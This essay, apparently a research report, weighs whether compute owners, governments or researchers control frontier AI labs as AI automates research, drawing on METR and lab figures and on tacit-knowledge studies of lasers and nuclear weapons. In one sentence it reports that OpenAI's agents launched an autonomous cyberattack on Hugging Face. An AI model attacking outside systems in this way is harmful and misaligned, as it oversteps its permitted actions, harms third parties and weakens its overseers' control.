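| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | SpaceX, with outside investors in some sites |

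Epoch AI infers these amounts from power use, spending and press reports, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from other companies, which could in principle raise the price, refuse to renew a contract or keep the next chips for themselves. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI belong to companies that own data centres, so the same executives control the research and most of the machines it runs on. If power does pass to the owners of compute, Google looks like the biggest winner. It has a frontier lab and the largest stock of chips, designs chips of its own, and rents computers to Anthropic.

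Owning computers gives a company little power while several owners compete for the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from more than one company, and both want to own some of their compute. The owners also haven't tried very hard to keep compute from their rivals, since Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents to both of them. That might change if chips became so valuable for research that a company gained more from using them than from renting them out.

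The five frontier labs in the table together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the labs inside Google and Meta probably use less than half of what their parent companies own. The rest goes to advertising, video recommendations, search and cloud customers. A state that wanted as much compute as a frontier lab uses could therefore look for it at the cloud companies and leave the labs' own capacity alone, though some of the chips are old, scattered or abroad.

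Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect that if better software alone can keep AI progress going, power will concentrate among those who own the existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needs better chips, the companies that design and make them gain indirect power, as do places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress needs many more chips, power spreads across mining, construction and energy, which could favour China and the Gulf states. Progress that depends on hardware also faces longer delays, since training a new model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. A severe compute bottleneck could therefore spread power among more countries and companies, even though it makes each chip more valuable.

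### What the state owns

Governments own very little of this compute, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "other" category, which would include any that governments own.

The US government's best-known machine is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that mainly simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 accelerator chips, each roughly equal to an H100 at the arithmetic AI uses. Together they provide less than 3 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and about 0.2 per cent of the world total. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans for Solstice, which would have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It would be equal to perhaps 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year. Intelligence agencies have their own machines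 but don't publish their size.

The state also rents computing power. In 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. So if power passes to whoever owns the computers today, it passes to a few very large companies, and the state gains only if it can control computers it doesn't own.

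### Why buildings are more exposed than people

A state has a better chance of taking control of data centres than of researchers, since a data centre can't quit or move abroad. Its chips do the same work for a new owner, as long as competent people keep it running. Data centres are also hard to hide. OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as 1.5 million American homes, and the companies that supply that much power can't fail to notice.

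The state can use electricity supply as leverage over data centres without seizing them. In an emergency, federal law lets the energy secretary give temporary orders on how power companies generate and deliver electricity. Government has even more leverage over new sites, which need grid connections and permits before they can open. But much of that leverage belongs to local authorities rather than Washington. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. A county council may therefore obstruct a president who wants more compute for a favoured lab.

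The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The US government already decides where Nvidia may sell its best products, and it could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. Cutting off deliveries would quickly shrink a lab's share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A lab with 9 per cent of the total, roughly OpenAI's share, would have less than 3 per cent after a year without new chips.

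A state that seized data centres would also see its share of computing power shrink just as fast unless it kept buying computers, and the owners it had expropriated would be reluctant to build more data centres. They could build their next sites abroad, as large American cloud companies often do already. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. The armed forces and civilian agencies run their own software on these companies' clouds, so the companies are better placed to resist than a lab that only rents computers.

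The state would probably do better to influence who gets computing capacity than to try to change who owns it. For example, it could offer permits and electricity to a cloud company that gave priority to government work. This would put pressure on a lab that rents computers from the company, and the lab's researchers would have no government order to refuse.

### Why a data centre does not by itself produce a frontier model

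Owning a lot of chips is not enough to build a leading AI lab. Microsoft and Amazon are among the world's largest owners of AI compute, yet Epoch AI judges their own AI labs to be much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. This is partly a matter of priorities, since both companies choose to rent many of their chips to others. But Meta made frontier AI a priority, and its lab still fell behind despite having nearly as much compute as Anthropic.

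Compute doesn't determine which leading company is ahead either. At the end of 2025 Anthropic probably had about a third less compute than OpenAI, and a few months later it announced Mythos Preview, the model that led the White House to resume talks. The Chinese labs are perhaps a few months behind the American ones, although Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. They may have access to more through renting and smuggling, and they can learn from what American labs publish and sell. Even so, a large advantage in chips has given the United States only a fairly short lead.

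Pilz and colleagues treat compute as a main determinant of what a model can do, but they add that using it well is a difficult engineering problem that takes talented researchers. A state that seized a data centre would face that problem immediately. It would have to decide which experiments to run, and it may have to rewrite software that one lab wrote for Google's chips to run on Nvidia's.

All of this evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the research. If a lab's model could do all of the research itself, anyone with its weights and enough chips would have a research staff too. The cloud companies are already close to that position, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run in their data centres. Contracts, encryption and access controls stop a cloud company from using a lab's weights for itself. These would protect a lab less against a government that took over the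 data centre and could order the lab to hand over its encryption keys.

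## How much AI research is automated, and what people still do

The four positions differ first on how close AI is to doing a lab's research without the lab's people. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026, and one outside group has studied Anthropic from the inside. The figures measure different things, such as agents' running time, lines of code, completed tasks and the pace at which models improve. AI's share of the work looks large on some measures and small on others.

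### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

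Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and that METR thought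 most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 may be the more accurate estimate. METR could not determine which explanation is correct.

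METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

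New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR had unpublished evidence that helped it separate the causes of faster progress at Anthropic.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some of the measures behind the conclusions, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides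 its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the most important question, how much of the change AI caused. METR has some reason to be lenient with Anthropic, since it notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR published these facts itself, and an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have drawn so much attention to what Anthropic removed.

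Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly during 2026. In April it said the effect was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In August it told the public that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just under two times, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

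Anthropic crosses that threshold if it reaches twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. METR's staff disagree with the company about whether it has already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks the main threshold has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

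### How much of the work AI does

According to OpenAI, by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread over many agents running at once. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a human hour, AI would be doing about three-quarters of the work, not far from the 90 per cent in the walkout example. But an hour that an agent wastes on a dead end counts the same as an hour in which it fixes a serious bug, so the ratio measures effort rather than results.

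Spending has the same weakness, though it shows that researchers find the agents worth using. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users' bills were as high as $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million over 250 working days. A researcher who resigned would lose this support unless the next employer could afford it too, so the researchers who use agents most have fewer attractive places to go.

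Success rates are a better measure of what the agents achieve. In November OpenAI published a second account, *The jagged frontier*, named for the agents' uneven performance. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports its main result, that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

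OpenAI's "research intern" is less advanced than its name might suggest. Under human direction, it can do some tasks that take a few days, but the company's agents still fail at or need help with about half the tasks that take a few hours. In the six months before September, agents needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

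The 46 per cent success rate is also hard to compare over time. It covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably keep much of the work they expect an agent to get wrong. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down even while AI does more of the research. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

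Falling attendance at office hours is one of the clearest signs of change at OpenAI, though nobody designed it as a measure. Several teams used to hold these sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Fewer researchers came during 2026 as agents became good at fixing such problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions so that it can work on other improvements.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

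Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended engineering problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76 per cent figure depends partly on how well Claude can recognise its own failures.

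### How much more each researcher gets done

Labs have mostly learned about productivity by asking their staff. In March, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. In October, staff who replied to informal polls with emoji put the average at about 12 times with the best internal model.

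People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, chiefly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. That refusal is a sign that the tools had become useful. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk.

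In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the straightforward meaning of a fourfold productivity gain is that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Someone who writes code ten times as fast but still thinks and argues at the usual speed is much less than ten times as productive. According to the essay, Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached a fourfold gain in this sense in April.

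Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried in July to estimate the gain in research output from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else, the simplest version of the economists' formula gives about 2.8 times as much output (8 to the power of 0.5). The result hardly changes if code is assumed to be easier or harder to substitute for other work. If it is harder, researchers shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees time for everything else.

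The quality of the code affects the estimate more. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people use it to build tools they wouldn't have bothered to build before. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to about two. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues disagreed with the method.

Cotra reasons in the other direction, from METR's estimate of overall progress to the help researchers must be getting. Models improve because labs train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips grows as before, labour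 must increase by a factor of nine (three squared). Cotra also allows for a range of assumptions and for good ideas getting harder to find, and reaches a rough figure of ten.

| Overall pace relative to the old one | Pace of better methods | Labour needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

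The table applies the basic version of the same calculation, without the allowance for harder ideas, to the other figures that METR considered possible, and attributes all of the acceleration to AI. At the low end, the result is almost the same as Kwa's for the spring. At the high end, it is as if each researcher had 25 days for every calendar day. A small change in METR's estimate would have given a very different number, so the match between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the 12-fold that staff reported is weaker confirmation than it looks.

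Even the low figure would have been remarkable two years ago. But it measures how much more people get done with AI's help, and a lab may still need a researcher who gets ten times as much done. Whether it does depends on what that researcher contributes.

### What people still do

OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic similarly says people are still better than AI at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

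OpenAI made one of these decisions publicly after its agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, as Fortune reported. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. Managers are accountable for a decision like that whatever an agent recommends, so they have a reason to keep making it themselves.

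OpenAI classified what its agents write by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Between January and August, the agents' output grew in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. That share probably understates AI's contribution to planning, because a decision about which of two experiments to run might take a sentence, while a large program takes thousands of lines.

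Anthropic has tested AI's judgement more directly. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open problem, took a step that later proved to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's step. In November 2025 the best model won 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

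Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, which made the researchers easy to beat. These percentages therefore do not show that AI now has better judgement than they do. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researchers were right. The improvement over five months is more informative, because every model faced the same moments.

Claude does even better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

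In another trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the models Anthropic sells. If promising results often fail at full scale, someone has to judge which ones are worth the compute, and researchers are supposed to be good at that.

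Both labs' figures put them in the middle of the three stages, where AI does most tasks under human direction. They are often at level 4 on Epoch AI's scale for writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, which means an agent takes a broad request and a person approves the result. But they look closer to level 1 or 2 for choosing what to work on. METR similarly reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life". If OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the hard inference work, they have not reached the last stage either.

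### Whether a small essential group will remain

As AI takes over more tasks, people's work increasingly consists of the tasks it can't do. OpenAI expects these tasks to become the main bottlenecks, along with compute. This could give the remaining researchers more power for a while, because a lab that has sped up everything else loses more when it has to wait for them. If Anthropic really does work twice as fast as it used to, a month's stoppage would lose it as much progress as it once made in two months.

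Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt that the group will keep much power. The first is that brilliant ideas may matter less than people think. Inventions on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. On this view, a lab that lost its best thinkers would keep making steady progress for some time, and might not notice the damage until it needed a new idea. jhallard would say that the steady work also takes judgement, since somebody has to work out why a large training run did worse than expected.

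The second is that research judgement may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic's score of 64 per cent and the rapid rise in Claude's success on open-ended problems give this some support. Judgement about the largest runs will probably be the hardest to learn, because a lab does few of them, each is very expensive, and the results may take months. This leaves AI with far less to practise on than it has for finding bugs.

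The essential group may also contain different people from those the labs are famous for. Inference engineers now seem harder to replace than people who watch training runs, although watching training runs once seemed to depend on a craft that nobody could write down. Agents complete 25 per cent of complex inference tasks, and as that share surely grows, the group will change again. A government that wanted to keep these people happy, or an executive who wanted to retain them, would have to keep checking who they were. We can't tell from either lab's figures how many such people there are, because both labs counted tasks rather than the people able to do them.

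The group of people whose skills the lab can't replace will probably keep shrinking, though perhaps not smoothly. People may go on approving large runs and releases long after AI could do it, because the company or the law requires it. But if approval is all they contribute, the lab can appoint someone else, so they would have authority in the company but could offer it almost no protection.

### Forecasts of an automated researcher

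Several people who follow AI progress closely found in 2026 that their forecasts had been too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. That problem seems to have continued, judging by the title of a later METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

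Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research moved in the same direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when an AI system designs and builds its own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was surprised mainly that METR and others were surprised, since people at the labs had been saying as much for months.

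| Who | When | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic cofounder | May 2026 | A 60 per cent chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly near-full automation by the end of that year |
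| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds |

These four claims are about different things. OpenAI's date is a company goal for a system that would work under human supervision. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* describes an interview in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he did not expect AI to be as smart as people in every way by 2028 and argued that it wouldn't need to be. Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's internal figures, which implies that Claude does not yet lead most of the company's research. Cotra calls the one-year figure a naive extrapolation.

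Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details of what METR learned about bottlenecks, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that labs still need more people or chips to keep accelerating. Extrapolating from a single year is also risky because some of that year's gain came from causes other than AI.

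The goal and forecast dates are all before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. jhallard supposed that an administration might not wait for automation because its successor would benefit. But if any of these dates is roughly right, the officials now dealing with the labs could still be in office when the labs stop needing most of their researchers.

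## Whether a lab's know-how passes into its AI systems

Tacit knowledge gives researchers much of their leverage because a government can't copy it, but automation may move it into systems that a government can copy. When an AI system takes over a job, the skill the job requires has to be in the system's weights, its instructions or the software around it, so whoever has the system also has the skill.

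How much a new owner would gain depends on how much of the lab's know-how passes into its AI systems. Sociologists were studying why tacit knowledge is hard to pass on long before anyone tried to automate AI research.

### What laser builders could not learn from articles

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) studied how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It was inexpensive, and anyone who had already built one could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

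Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from visits and telephone calls, or by taking on someone who already knew how. One visit was often not enough, so people had to go back or call again. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. But the builders could not have written everything down even if they had wanted to, because they did not know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that most people thought unimportant. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave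 the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but two others built working lasers without that precision, one by filing the electrodes roughly into shape and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Such delays can be long. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. But newcomers sometimes manage on their own. A British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version of the laser at most six months after the Canadians did.

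### What bomb designers could not put in a textbook

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that know-how can disappear when people stop using it. They wrote that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had all the documents.

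MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that the physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought designing the bomb would be fairly simple once they had the nuclear material. Their first plan had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical problems, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, were much harder than expected.

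Copying the atomic bomb was also hard. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American design, but the Soviet team still had to redo the calculations and experiments. It took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who by then had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. The designers said they still needed judgement to know when to trust the programs. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the country had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

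MacKenzie acknowledges that these findings have weaknesses. The countries that copied the bomb also had to produce plutonium or uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. And every country's first bomb seems to have worked.

The end of US nuclear testing in 1992 provides partial evidence on this argument. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that some years later Linton Brooks, the official in charge of the weapons laboratories, said the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit on one bus. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* explains that the laboratories have used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train a new generation, although their managers say the weapons'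 reliability still depends on expert judgement. So an organisation can keep some of its know-how without the full practice if it pays people to keep working on the problem.

### How automation records know-how

Automation gives labs a strong reason to write down their know-how. A new employee can ask colleagues how the team works, but an agent has only its training and whatever it can look up. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that learned this while building a software product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code in five months. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and background that the engineers took for granted. For example, the agents had no access to decisions the team had made in chat threads.

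The engineers therefore began storing their plans and a log of their decisions next to the code. They also turned some of their taste into rules that software checks, with error messages that include instructions for the agent on fixing the problem. The agents then apply an engineer's preference to every line they write, whether or not the engineer still works there.

The team's first manual for its agents failed, much as the bomb designer's textbook did. It was one enormous file that left the agents less room for the task, and its rules went out of date without anyone noticing. The engineers replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and an agent now regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. This arrangement has an advantage over a textbook because agents use the instructions every day, and the engineers can see from the agents' failures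 what is missing.

Agents also leave detailed records of their work. A researcher who spends an afternoon looking for a bug may save only the fix, but a log of an agent's session can include every command, every result and every correction from the researcher. Anthropic used records like these to test how well its models judge the next step in research. A lab could also use such records to train a model's judgement.

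Experiment logs also preserve knowledge of what didn't work. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and those who remember them are valuable partly because they can stop colleagues from repeating them. An automated lab can store the settings and results of every run, but a log contains only what somebody thought to measure. The laser builders, for example, would not have thought to record much about the electrical transformer.

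Labs could also transfer know-how without putting it into words. They could train a model on their own code and research records, or have it practise on old research problems with known outcomes, until it had something like an experienced researcher's sense of which results to trust. Frontier labs have published little about how much they do this.

If a lab's know-how does pass into its AI systems, that undermines an assumption behind the older studies. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't store or pass on by wholly impersonal means. A model's skill may be just as hard to put into words as a person's, but anyone who has the weights can copy it exactly, so a state could take the know-how without understanding it.

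### What a new owner could use

Suppose a government ordered a largely automated lab to hand over copies of everything it had.

| What the government would get | What it could do at once | What it might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the internal models | Run as many automated researchers as its chips allow | The tools and computer systems that the models work with |
| Code and instructions for agents | Give its own agents the lab's working methods | Infrastructure that matches the lab's |
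| Records of agents' work | Look up how the lab solved a problem, or train new models | A sense of which sessions contain good research |
| Experiment logs | Avoid repeating failures | Explanations for results that puzzled the lab |

The mismatch in infrastructure would probably delay the government but not stop it. Lopopolo warns that the agents' success depends heavily on how the team organised its code and tools, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment. But that team started with nothing and had a working product within five months. A government that also had the lab's models could use them to adapt the code to its own machines. It could also avoid much of the problem by leaving the lab's systems in place and taking control through the board, as in jhallard's nationalisation by patience.

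Knowing which records matter could be harder. An automated lab would have an enormous number, many out of date, and the best people to sort them would be the staff who had just lost their employer. Those staff could obey an order to cooperate and still be little help. One laser scientist told Collins that he had always told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Since visitors didn't know what to ask, they could leave without the most important facts. Officials questioning a lab's staff would have the same difficulty, though they could also question the lab's models, which may have less reason to withhold information.

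The new owner would also need to notice when the system was wrong. The bomb designers' programs sometimes gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood, and several models of an explosion could fit the same test. A model that was right about one weapon could therefore be badly wrong about the next. An automated researcher could likewise propose a method that does well in small experiments but fails in a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

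Automated checking still misses many bugs. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them. The rest would have got past both the reviewer and the engineers who wrote the code. A government with no experienced staff might take longer than the lab to find such mistakes.

At the current stage of automation, then, a copy of everything a lab has stored would be worth much more with a few dozen cooperative researchers than without them. If AI learns to judge results as well as those researchers do, the copy will include that judgement.

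### How know-how already travels between labs

Frontier labs have never kept their methods to themselves for long. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic took what they knew with them and built a leading lab within a few years. This is evidence that know-how moves between labs, but not that it can be written down, because the founders carried it in their heads. Four of the 12 main links that Collins traced between laser laboratories also involved people moving to another laboratory for a long period. Meta found that hiring the right people is not always enough.

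Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are better evidence that a rival can catch up without a lab's staff. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method.

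Knowing that something is possible helps a follower. According to MacKenzie, France began its bomb programme in earnest after Britain's first test disproved the idea that only a superpower could build a bomb. DeepSeek similarly knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would work, so it didn't have to use its limited compute to find out.

Followers can also copy a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. They need only an account, not the stronger model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek the same month.

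Both companies had a commercial interest in these complaints, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved. A company can also copy a model's abilities through distillation without learning how to build the next model. If it distils Claude's answers to coding problems, it does not learn which of Anthropic's experiments failed or how Anthropic chose its training data.

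This difference will shrink as models do more of the research. An automated researcher's answers would include plans for experiments, explanations of strange results and working training code. A rival that collected enough of these answers might learn a good deal of the lab's know-how. Labs would then have another reason to keep their best models internal.

A rival may not need to copy a lab's model to benefit from its know-how. jhallard mentions reports that xAI staff used Claude through the coding tool Cursor until Anthropic cut them off. xAI was in effect renting some of Anthropic's know-how, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

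The American government needs distillation less, because it could demand the weights. But the disputes give it some leverage over the labs. A lab can close fraudulent accounts, but it can't punish a company in China, so it needs the government's help to protect its lead. The spread of abilities also makes a lab less valuable to seize, because a foreign rival may have something similar within months.

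Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that the company thinks rivals could benefit from some of its methods just from reading a description. If a description is enough, that part of the know-how is secret but not tacit, and a government could order the lab to explain it.

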